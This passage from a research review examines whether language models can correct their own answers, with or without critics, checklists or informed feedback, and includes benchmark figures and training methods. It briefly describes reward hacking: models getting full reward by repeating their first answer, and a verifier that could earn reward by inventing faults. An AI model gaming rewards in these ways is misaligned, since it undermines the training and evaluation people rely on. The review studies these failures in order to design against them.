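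Current models often fail to fix their errors even when the feedback is accurate. *CCTU* (2026) tests models that use software tools under many constraints, and a program describes each violation to them in detail. After this feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors. Every other model corrected fewer than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%.

### RefineBench: the same models with and without the mark scheme

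*RefineBench* is the largest comparison of unaided and guided revision. It contains 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Some come from the California bar exam and from entrance essays set by South Korean universities. GPT-4.1 marked the answers against checklists averaging about ten yes-or-no criteria. Domain experts reviewed 854 of the criteria and judged 96% appropriate.

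In one experiment, 34 models had up to five turns per problem. Without outside feedback, their scores barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished highest, improving from 29.5% to 31.3%, and GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. Across all 34 models, the change from the first turn to the fifth ranged from a loss of 2.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.6.

In the guided condition, each turn told the model which checklist items its last answer had failed. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, and eleven of the 34 models scored above 90%. GPT-5 reached 79.0% and Llama 3.1 405B reached 64.9%, although the paper's abstract describes near-perfect results for proprietary models and for open models above 70 billion parameters.

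In a third condition, the model received the whole checklist without the failed items marked. The table gives the pass rate at the fifth turn for the two models tested in all three conditions.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the task and its own drafts | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The full checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| The items it had failed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

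For both models, most of the gain came from being given the criteria, and being told which ones they had missed added about 20 points more. The researchers infer that models can refine but have trouble identifying what to fix. On an essay question, though, a model may also lack information, because even careful checking may not reveal that the examiner wants a particular point. Mathematics is a fairer test of error-finding because the question itself determines what counts as right. The leading reasoning models did little better there, with changes on science and mathematics problems ranging from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.5. Law was the exception, with unaided gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

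In the partly guided condition, the feedback covered half of the checklist and the models had to infer the rest. They fixed the items in the feedback but continued to do poorly on the others. Partial criticism evidently did not lead them to review the rest of the answer, so if a critic reports half of the faults, the solver will probably fix roughly that half.

The guidance came from the same checklist used to grade the answer. The researchers had also generated most checklists from reference answers, so an item can contain part of the solution. A score of 98% therefore shows that a model can satisfy a checklist when told which items it missed, but not how much it would gain from a user or critic who had never seen the checklist.

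A model may also reason less on later turns. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 70% shorter after the first turn, and by the third it mostly confirmed that the previous answer was sound. This may be why the model's unaided score hardly changed (8.1% at the first turn and 7.9% at the fifth).

### Training a model to correct itself

All the results so far come from prompting. Training can change how a model responds to its own drafts, though its weights still stay fixed and it has no answer key while it refines an answer.

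The obvious way to train a model to correct itself is to collect examples of successful corrections and have the model imitate them. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that this mostly taught Gemini 1.5 Flash to leave its answers unchanged. Its best gain between first and second answer was 1.8 points. Models trained this way also got better at correcting the mistakes in the training data but worse at correcting the new mistakes they made themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, had a similar problem, because a model can get the full reward by writing the best first answer it can and then repeating it.

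Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards correct second answers while holding the first answers close to those of the original model, so that the model has to learn to revise. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

α(c₂ − c₁)

where α is a positive constant. A repair earns α, damage costs α, and an answer that stays right or stays wrong earns no bonus. The model learns from its own fresh mistakes throughout.

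Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent method, *CURE*, on models of three to seven billion parameters. One model learns to solve problems, judge its own solutions and write a short strategic hint for the next attempt. The reward for a hint depends on how the model's success rate with the hint compares with its average without one. An empty or misleading hint receives no reward or a penalty. The model learns to judge solutions by reproducing the correct verdict, which comes at the start of the training text. When the model tries again, it sees the problem and the hint but not its failed draft, because in pilot tests seeing the draft led it to repeat the same wrong answer.

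| Model | Test | First answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, untrained | MATH | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with SCoRe | MATH | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, untrained | HumanEval (code) | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro with SCoRe | HumanEval (code) | 52.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard reinforcement learning | Five maths tests | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with CURE | Five maths tests | 42.0% | 44.9% |

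("Untrained" here means without the extra training in self-correction. The SCoRe rows allow one revision, and the Qwen rows allow up to eight rounds.)

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Kumar and colleagues report that revising answers lowered accuracy by 11.2 points without SCoRe and raised it by 4.4 points with it. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones, so on mathematics SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. On code, most of the improvement came from repairs, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of all problems, while spoiled answers fell only from 4.9% to 3.0%.

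A tougher baseline is a model given as much training to get its first answer right. Trained only on single attempts, the model scored 61.8% on MATH without revision. SCoRe's second answer scores 2.6 points higher but requires an extra call. SCoRe trains the model for only one round of correction, so later rounds may not help.

Chen and colleagues compared a CURE-trained model with a baseline that started from the same Qwen model, received standard reinforcement learning and then ran through the same loop. The baseline gained 0.4 points on mathematics, compared with 2.9 for CURE. Training on the verdicts seems essential, because without it the model hardly improved from round to round. CURE's gain is modest given that it took up to eight rounds, and on MATH a majority vote over eight answers from the CURE-trained model did almost as well (82.6% against 82.8%).

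### Do the negative findings still hold for newer models?

Models generally cannot improve an answer by criticising it alone, but some recent results are more positive. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models with no outside feedback and found that, pooled across models, accuracy or score rose on every benchmark. The clearest gains came on SAT, a logic problem in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every listed condition holds. A solution can be very hard to find, but it is easy to check against the list. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. Self-correction made the answer worse on at most 2.1% of the problems. GPT-4 had not improved in Stechly and colleagues' graph-colouring test, where answers are also easy to check,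 so the newer models appear to be better at using an available check.

Gains were smaller on other tasks, particularly for the strongest model. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended questions and from 84.0% to 85.1% on multiple-choice ones, though the multiple-choice gain was not statistically significant. The model had few errors left to fix, and Stav and colleagues suggest that it may also have done much of its checking before giving its first answer. The average gain on this benchmark was larger for sub-tasks that two judge models had rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65).

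Some of the other gains have little to do with finding errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. It changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose only because nearly all of its first answers were wrong. A model that picked another option each time could produce much the same result. At those rates, accuracy would level off at about 14% over repeated rounds. The study has no control in which the model answers again without seeing its draft, so the effect of criticism can't be separated from the effect of a second try.

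The effect of a second pass on smaller open models is hard to predict. In Zhang's study of 29 such models, it lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a set of questions about cause and effect. Qwen3-Coder 30B gained 27.6 points on Corr2Cause, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 8.5 on BoolQ. Zhang also tried five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, starting from the same first answers, and average accuracy fell with all five. The neutral prompt did the least harm, and the prompts that pressed harder for a change made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

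## Does a separate critic do better than the solver itself?

Using another model as the critic can change three things at once, even if that model has no more information about the answer than the solver. The critic reads the draft as someone else's work. It may make different mistakes from the solver, so it can catch errors the solver would repeat. It may also be better at criticism, because it is larger or was trained for it. Most comparisons mix these causes, but a few experiments come close to isolating one.

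### The same error under another name

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether a model's correction of an error depends on whose text contains it. The same error was placed either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. One item asks for 1 + 1 and supplies the answer 3. The model ended its turn without correcting the 3 when it appeared in the model's own reply, but answered that the sum was 2 when the 3 came from the user.

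A model that corrects the user's error clearly has the knowledge to correct its own. Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − P(internal)/P(external)

where each P is the share of items on which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. A value of 0 means that authorship makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that the model corrects none of the errors in its own reply. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Two closed models also had a sizeable blind spot, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

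Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows the average share of items that the 14 models answered correctly.

| Type of error | In the model's own reply | Own reply followed by "Wait" | In the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Errors inserted into GSM8K solutions | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
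| Real model errors on harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Every item contains an error, so these rates measure only how often a model repairs wrong answers. "Wait" may also lead a model to abandon right answers, as "Are you sure?" did in the FlipFlop experiment, but this test can't measure how often that happens.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the usual instruction datasets, the median example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hmm", while the medians in two large collections of reasoning traces are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%. Models that already had reasoning training showed little or no blind spot, so changing the label on the draft should matter much less for them.

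The effect is also smaller when the model made the errors itself. Tsui collected mistakes that three models with seven to eight billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then presented each mistake to the same model as the user's text. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They probably lacked the knowledge to catch some of the others, and they might have caught some of the same mistakes on any second look. An ordinary refinement loop also removes part of the handicap already, because the critic responds to a new request to review a draft and does not have to interrupt its own sentence.

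### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain the blind spot through the way errors spread inside a model. They describe the model's internal state at step t as a vector hₜ. A matrix Jₜ, the Jacobian, gives the effect of a small disturbance in one state on the next. The product of these matrices gives the effect over T steps:

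F = J₁J₂…J_T

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Roughly, a disturbance can persist or grow if ρ is at least 1, and it dies out if ρ is below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1, since the error then shapes the model's later predictions and makes a wrong continuation look natural. They also argue that a marker such as "Wait" works if κ, the relative size of the disturbance it causes, exceeds a threshold:

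κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The measurements fit the first claim. Two models with ordinary fine-tuning had an estimated ρ above 1 and blind spots above 60%, while two reasoning models had an estimated ρ below 1 and blind spots below 10%. But the sample is only four text models, and reasoning models differ from the others in many ways besides ρ.

The claim about "Wait" is internally inconsistent. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any marker should work on exactly the models that have a blind spot. To reproduce the 89.3% reduction, Petrova and Vejsiu set ρ to 0.95, where their own theorem predicts no blind spot. In their proof, they also treat an external error as fixed text and an internal error as a disturbance in the model's state, although Tsui inserted both as text. Finally, they report an average blind spot of 64.5% for the four models before any intervention, but their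 figures for the individual models average about 36%.

Tsui's measurements inside two models suggest that more than one mechanism is involved. The difference between the internal and external versions corresponds to a consistent direction in the model's activations. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations along this direction, towards the state for a user's error, raised correction of its "own" GSM8K errors from 2% to 26%. "Wait" worked better, even though it hardly moved the activations in that direction.

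### Different models, different mistakes

A new label does not help a critic that shares the solver's misconceptions. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models that checked their own answers, answers from the same model family and answers from other families. They used 37 models and nine sets of problems. The checking model, or verifier, read a problem and an answer and judged whether the answer was right. Their main measure is

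verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy

This estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept drawing new answers until the critic accepted one. The solver doesn't revise its answers, so the results apply to the critic's verdicts but not its comments.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written. Authorship in Tsui's sense can't fully explain this, because the verifier always received the answer as material to judge.

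For 12 of the models, Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the solution texts were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's text was more similar to their own. One possible cause is self-preference, a bias towards text that looks like the model's own. Another is correlated errors, where both models make the same mistake, so the verifier's own working confirms the wrong answer. Text similarity alone isn't enough to separate these causes, but shared mistakes probably matter, since verifiers often check an answer by solving the problem themselves.

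Reasoning training made models worse at checking their own answers and better at checking answers from other model families. The researchers suggest that reasoning models already do much of their self-checking while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Mathematics, Sudoku and logic problems gave larger gains than questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

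Part of the advantage of checking across families may come from differences in solver strength. A strong model mostly sees the work of weaker solvers when it checks other families, but the work of a strong solver when it checks itself. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. The comparison covered only problems on which every solver had produced at least one wrong answer, so harder questions alone do not explain the gap.

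Weak solvers tend to contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to see. In a strong solver's wrong answer, an early slip such as a missed case often carries through consistently, so the argument looks sound. The rate at which the critic flags wrong answers, s, is therefore lower for better solvers. With the retry rates from the earlier worked example (R = 25% and D = 20%) and a critic that flags 5% of right answers, reducing s from 68% to 17% lowers the limit of the recursion from 94% to 81%. A critic that helps a weak solver could therefore reduce a strong solver's accuracy, unless the strong solver is also better at revising.

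Problem difficulty mainly affected how well verifiers recognized correct answers. On hard problems, verifiers often failed to find the solution themselves and then rejected a correct answer because it differed from their own. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the verifier's own solution in 39% of these false rejections.

A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where its judgement improved steadily with its ability to solve them. It helped little on the hardest problems. When the solver was strong, using GPT-4o as the verifier raised accuracy barely more than using Qwen2.5 7B, and neither raised it by more than about ten points. These results cover only verdicts, so a stronger critic might still write more useful comments.

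### Which role repays a larger model?

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested comments and revisions as well as verdicts in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*. They split the solver's work between a generator, which writes the draft, and a refiner, which revises it after reading the critique. They varied the model size of the generator, critic and refiner one at a time, keeping the other two at the largest size. The main experiments used six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on five tasks. A second set of experiments used four Gemma 3 models.

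The table's middle columns give the difference between the best and worst scores as the Qwen3 model in one role changes size. The last column gives the average gain from adding the smallest critic to a pipeline whose refiner would otherwise revise without feedback. Its two figures come from the runs that varied the generator and the refiner.

| Task | Generator | Critic | Refiner | Gain from a 0.6B critic |
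|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 and 10.3 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 and 5.2 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 8.0 and 7.9 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 and 11.1 |
| Completing a story | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 and 4.0 |

(The story scores are GPT-4's ratings. The other figures are percentage points.)

The critic's size mattered less than the generator's or the refiner's on every task, with both model families. The refiner's size always mattered most with Qwen3, but the generator's mattered more on three of the five tasks with Gemma 3. Still, in meeting planning the best and worst critics differed by nine points, close to the average gain from using the smallest critic instead of none.

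Sample critiques from the 0.6B and 32B models suggest why the differences were modest. On the logic puzzles, human reviewers judged 64% of the small critic's comments and 70% of the large critic's to be free of misleading advice. The large critic differed mainly in finding more errors. In one meeting plan, both critics flagged that a 75-minute meeting was scheduled for only an hour, but only the large one flagged that another meeting fell outside a participant's free time.

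A small refiner could make a good draft worse. With a 32B generator and critic, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size scored below the original draft. The researchers examined 50 failures of the 0.6B refiner. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, and the refiner had usually changed correct parts of the draft while trying to follow it. In the other nine, the 0.6B refiner followed bad advice that the 32B refiner ignored.

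The no-critique baseline shows that a critique is better than an unguided revision, but these failures show that an unguided revision can be worse than the draft. Yang, Harris and colleagues also tested only the smallest critic against this baseline, and for only one round. When they varied the critic, it was never larger than the refiner. The experiment therefore supports using a cheaper critic, but it can't show how much a solver gains from a critic stronger than itself.

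### Training a critic on useful corrections

An older experiment paired a weak solver with stronger critics, and the choice of critic made a large difference. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as the solver and trained critics of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The critics had no access to the correct answers at test time.

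Their method for making training data, AutoMathCritique, has three stages:

1. **Collect flawed solutions.** The solver's own failures supply some of them. For others, the method increases the randomness partway through a correct solution, or instructs the model to insert a particular kind of mistake. It then knows roughly where the error lies.
2. **Write critiques.** GPT-4o judges each solution step by step up to the first error. For flawed solutions it also sees a correct reference solution and any known details of the mistake.
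3. **Test the critiques.** The solver tries ten revisions with each critique, and the method keeps the critique only if more than 30% of them succeed. A single success could be luck, or the solver could have ignored the advice.

GPT-4o wrote the resulting 76,321 critiques as an informed critic, but the models trained on them had to find errors without the extra information. The table gives the solver's accuracy after one critique and revision.

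| Critic | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 17.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.4% | 25.6% |
| Trained Llama 3 8B | 63.3% | 24.3% |
| Trained Llama 3 70B | 76.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 40.0% |

A critic much stronger than the solver can work out the answer and pass it on, which is answer leakage even though nobody gave the critic the answer. In one of the published examples, the solver counted five positive whole numbers for which x² + 4x + 4 is less than 20, and the critic told it the correct count was two. Such leakage may explain much of the contrast with *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation*, where critic size had little effect. The stronger model might also do better by answering directly. With GPT-4 Turbo as critic, the solver reached 77.9% on GSM8K, while GPT-4 Turbo alone scored above 90% in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

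The 8B critic is a fairer test because it is no larger than the solver. Xi and colleagues compared it with a solver trained to correct its own drafts without written criticism. That solver reached 60.1% on GSM8K and 24.2% on MATH. The separate critic led by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on MATH, and by 8.2 and 4.6 points after a majority vote over five answers. But the critic was trained on about 76,000 critiques and the self-correcting solver on only about 8,000 corrections, so even these leads may be due more to training than to using a separate model.

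AutoMathCritique uses successful revisions to filter its data, but the critic then learns only to imitate the critiques that remain. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that imitation can teach a critic to judge answers without teaching it to help the solver improve them. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model. On answers to the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the critic's share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the solver's accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0% after revision.

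The improvement in verdicts may be less impressive than it looks. If the tested answers were correct as rarely as the solver's usually are, a critic that rejected every answer would have been right about 86% of the time. Tang and colleagues also found that the critic often reached a correct verdict through faulty reasoning, and that its advice was vague or merely restated the problem.

RefCritic therefore continues with reinforcement learning and rewards the critic for the revisions that follow its advice:

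reward = v + λu

Here v is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The term u is the share of eight revised answers that are right, and it counts only if the draft was wrong and the critic said so. The constant λ sets the weight of useful advice. Because generating revisions takes a lot of compute, the researchers trained for 600 steps with λ = 0 and then for 300 steps with λ = 1.

The table gives accuracy after one round for two solvers. Each critic started from the same model as its solver. Olympiad is a collection of mathematical olympiad problems.

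| Critic | Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | R1-Distill 14B, AIME 2025 | R1-Distill 14B, Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 45.8% | 49.1% | 77.7% |
| The solver itself | 14.5% | 45.8% | 50.0% | 78.8% |
| Trained by imitation | 15.0% | 46.6% | 51.3% | 78.7% |
| Plus reward for verdicts | 18.5% | 51.4% | 55.1% | 80.4% |
| Plus reward for revisions | 21.2% | 55.7% | 56.3% | 80.3% |

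The final critic clearly beat self-critique, but the reward for revisions accounts for only part of the gain. Tang and colleagues tested whether longer training also helped by giving a second Qwen2.5 critic the extra training steps without the revision reward. With that critic, the solver scored 19.6% on AIME 2025 and 53.6% on Olympiad, so the revision reward itself added 1.6 points on AIME 2025 and 2.1 on Olympiad. For the reasoning model, the final stage added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and lowered the Olympiad score by 0.1 points.

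During reinforcement learning, the average Qwen2.5 critique also grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so some of the gain may come from the critic solving the problem at greater length. A useful control would have been to give the solver the same training and number of tokens. The gains were smaller outside mathematics. With the reasoning model, a round of criticism and revision added 3.1 points on a coding test and 0.6 on graduate-level science questions.

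### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the solver to be its own critic

Proofs are harder to judge than numerical answers because a correct conclusion can rest on a faulty argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a critic for proofs and then trained the solver to match it. When they asked the original solver to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

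**Scoring proofs.** Mathematicians rated model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its rating. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted rating and the mathematician's rating.

**Checking the criticism.** A verifier can earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invents the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of its scores did not change.

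**Rewarding candid self-assessment.** The solver then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. If both follow the required format, the reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the predicted score) × (quality of the assessment)

A complete proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the solver describes its faults well, and 0 if the solver calls it perfect. The solver therefore scores highest by finding and fixing faults before it submits the proof.

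A better solver makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier needs harder training examples to keep catching them. The system analysed each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported faults. It gave a proof the lowest reported score if enough valid analyses supported that score, and a score of 1 if no analysis found a real fault. It sent unclear cases to human experts or dropped them from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

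At test time, the final model both writes and checks the proofs, so the system no longer has a separate critic. The most expensive procedure combines parallel sampling with refinement:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times.
2. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that report faults.
3. The model writes one revision for each pair, which gives up to 512 new proofs, and these update the pool.
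4. The cycle repeats for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

With this procedure, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts, not the model itself, marked the selected proofs. However, the procedure used a very large amount of computation, and the competition results include no run that used the same amount without criticism.

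Another experiment gives some evidence about the effect of revision itself. On problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, the average proof score rose as the model went from one attempt to as many as eight, revising after each self-assessment. The team scored the proofs with its own verifier, which it had also used to train the solver, so these scores are weaker evidence than the experts' marks. In the competitions, the model usually identified the real faults in the proofs it could not complete. Aletheia, a later mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, also writes, checks and revises its solutions in natural language.

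## How far do answers improve when the critic knows what is correct?

An informed critic can flag every wrong answer and accept every right one. In the notation used earlier, s is 1 and f is 0, so accuracy depends on R, the chance that a retry corrects a flagged wrong answer. If solvers made full use of correct feedback, a few rounds would fix nearly every error within their ability. A 2025 study of exam questions found that five solvers fixed far fewer. A 2026 study of rule-bound writing tasks found the same in many models, but the strongest ones ended with almost perfect scores.

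### Ten attempts with an informed critic

In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a solver had up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, the solver received feedback and read the question again, together with all of its earlier answers and the comments on them. The loop ended at the first right answer. The researchers compared three levels of feedback:

- **A bare verdict.** The message said that the answer was incorrect and asked for another.
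- **Informed self-reflection.** The solver's own model saw the correct answer, plus a worked solution if the dataset had one, and explained which step had gone wrong.
- **Reflection by a stronger model.** GPT-4.1 mini did the same job with the same material.

The prompt for both kinds of reflection included an instruction not to reveal the answer. A filter also replaced the final answer with "[masked]" but left the steps leading up to it, so on a mathematics problem the solver could receive most of a worked solution and have little left to do. On multiple-choice questions, the filter removed the letter of the correct option but could not detect a description of that option's content.

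The nine tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), and multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 10 and base 16. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

With GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect at ordinary multiplication. In base 16, no solver exceeded 20% accuracy, although the feedback left the partial products visible and hid only the final sum. Some of that failure is due to the critic, because GPT-4.1 mini also makes mistakes in base-16 arithmetic.

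### What the target accuracy measures

Some feedback was wrong or vague, so even a solver that made full use of it would not have answered everything correctly. The researchers therefore compared each result with a target accuracy, the score such a solver would get. Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

The target rests on a classification of the questions that remained unsolved. OpenAI's o4-mini read the full record of attempts and comments for each of Claude's failures and attributed it to resistance to feedback, poor feedback or something else. In effect, the target adds the failures attributed to resistance back to the final score:

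target = A + (1 − A)q

Here A is the final accuracy and q is the share of remaining failures that o4-mini attributed to resistance. If A is 90% and q is 65%, the target is 96.5%. The table gives q for the two versions of Claude.

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

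Two people labelled a sample of 50 errors from each task, and their labels agreed with o4-mini's 96% of the time. Poor feedback caused most of the other failures, accounting for 25% to 31% of all failures on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA.

By this formula, the distance between a solver's score and its target is (1 − A)q, which is the share of all questions that ended in resistance. The paper's two main results, that solvers level off below the target and that resistance causes most of the remaining failures, therefore depend on the same judgements by o4-mini. Some of the percentages are also based on very small counts. For example, six failures out of seven would give the 85.7% reported on GPQA.

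"Resistance" is also a broad label. The instructions to o4-mini defined it as a failure to incorporate feedback properly, which covers both a solver that ignores a correct hint and one that tries to follow the hint but cannot carry out the algebra. Better prompting might help in the first case, but the second needs a more capable solver or a more explicit hint.

### Is the advice worth more than another attempt?

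With oracle stopping, accuracy could not fall in any condition, so a rising curve alone is weak evidence that the feedback helped. Comparing feedback with the bare verdict is more useful, since both conditions allow the same number of attempts and use the same stopping rule. The table shows how much higher the Llama solvers' final accuracy was with GPT-4.1 mini's comments than with the bare verdict.

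| Solver | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 points | +6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 points | +13.1 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 points | +10.6 points |

Maverick had the highest final scores, 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so Maverick solved 22 with the comments and 14 with the bare verdict. That is a large gain, but 22 out of 30 is consistent with a true success rate of about 56% to 86%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that newer and stronger models may respond better to good feedback. The AIME results support this only weakly, because Scout led the other two models by two problems.

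Specific feedback also worked better in a similar comparison on a different task. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) had models translate English requirements into a formal logic about timing. The control condition replaced each correction with a generic message that the translation was incorrect and the model should try again. All four models were more accurate with specific feedback, by 9.6 to 26.5 points, and the two small Qwen2.5 models improved most.

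Another analysis in *Feedback Friction* shows that the loop can solve questions that the solver almost never gets right alone. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 and grouped the questions by how often the model answered correctly. In five-digit multiplication, 360 of the 450 questions fell in the lowest group, where the model succeeded at most 10% of the time. Accuracy on these questions rose from 5.0% on the first attempt to 73.1% after the last round. Even if the model had a 10% chance of solving each question per attempt, ten independent attempts would solve only about 65% of them. Multiplication questions also have no answer choices to eliminate, so the feedback must have contributed something beyond the extra tries.

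### Failing to rule out wrong options

Elimination alone can solve multiple-choice questions, as the random guesses on CommonsenseQA showed. Elimination takes at most four attempts on GPQA, which has four options per question, and at most ten on MMLU Pro. A final score of 96.5% on GPQA is therefore lower than elimination alone would achieve.

With only the verdict, Maverick finished at 85.9% on GPQA. It got about 28 of the 198 questions wrong ten times in a row, although the verdicts had given it enough information to find every answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that solvers often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. This is the study's clearest evidence of resistance to feedback, because avoiding those options requires no scientific knowledge or difficult reasoning.

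The researchers tried two ways of making the answers more varied. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, by 0.15 each round made the answers more diverse, but the extra variety seldom led to the right one. They then had the solver generate 25 answers per round and discarded any final answer it had already given. This helped on both multiple-choice and open questions, though accuracy stayed below the target.

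That remaining shortfall is surprising on GPQA, because each question has only three wrong options. The procedure selected an untried option whenever any of the 25 samples contained one, so a solver could fail all ten rounds only if, in at least seven of them, no sample contained a new option. More sampling cannot help a solver that gives the same few answers every time. Answers in an unreadable format could account for a few of the failures.

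### Searching for the cause of resistance

The researchers asked solvers whether they understood the feedback and whether they would change their view of the problem. Solvers answered yes to each question more than 95% of the time, but often repeated the mistake in their next attempt.

In one example, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. It assumed the region was a smaller rectangle with half the side lengths, and answered 1/4 instead of 1/2. The critic explained that the boundaries are the perpendicular bisectors of the lines from the centre to the corners, which generally run at an angle. Scout restated this correctly and wrote that its understanding had changed, but its next attempt described the region as a square and gave 1/4 again. Asking the solver therefore isn't a reliable way for a designer to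 find out whether a critique worked.

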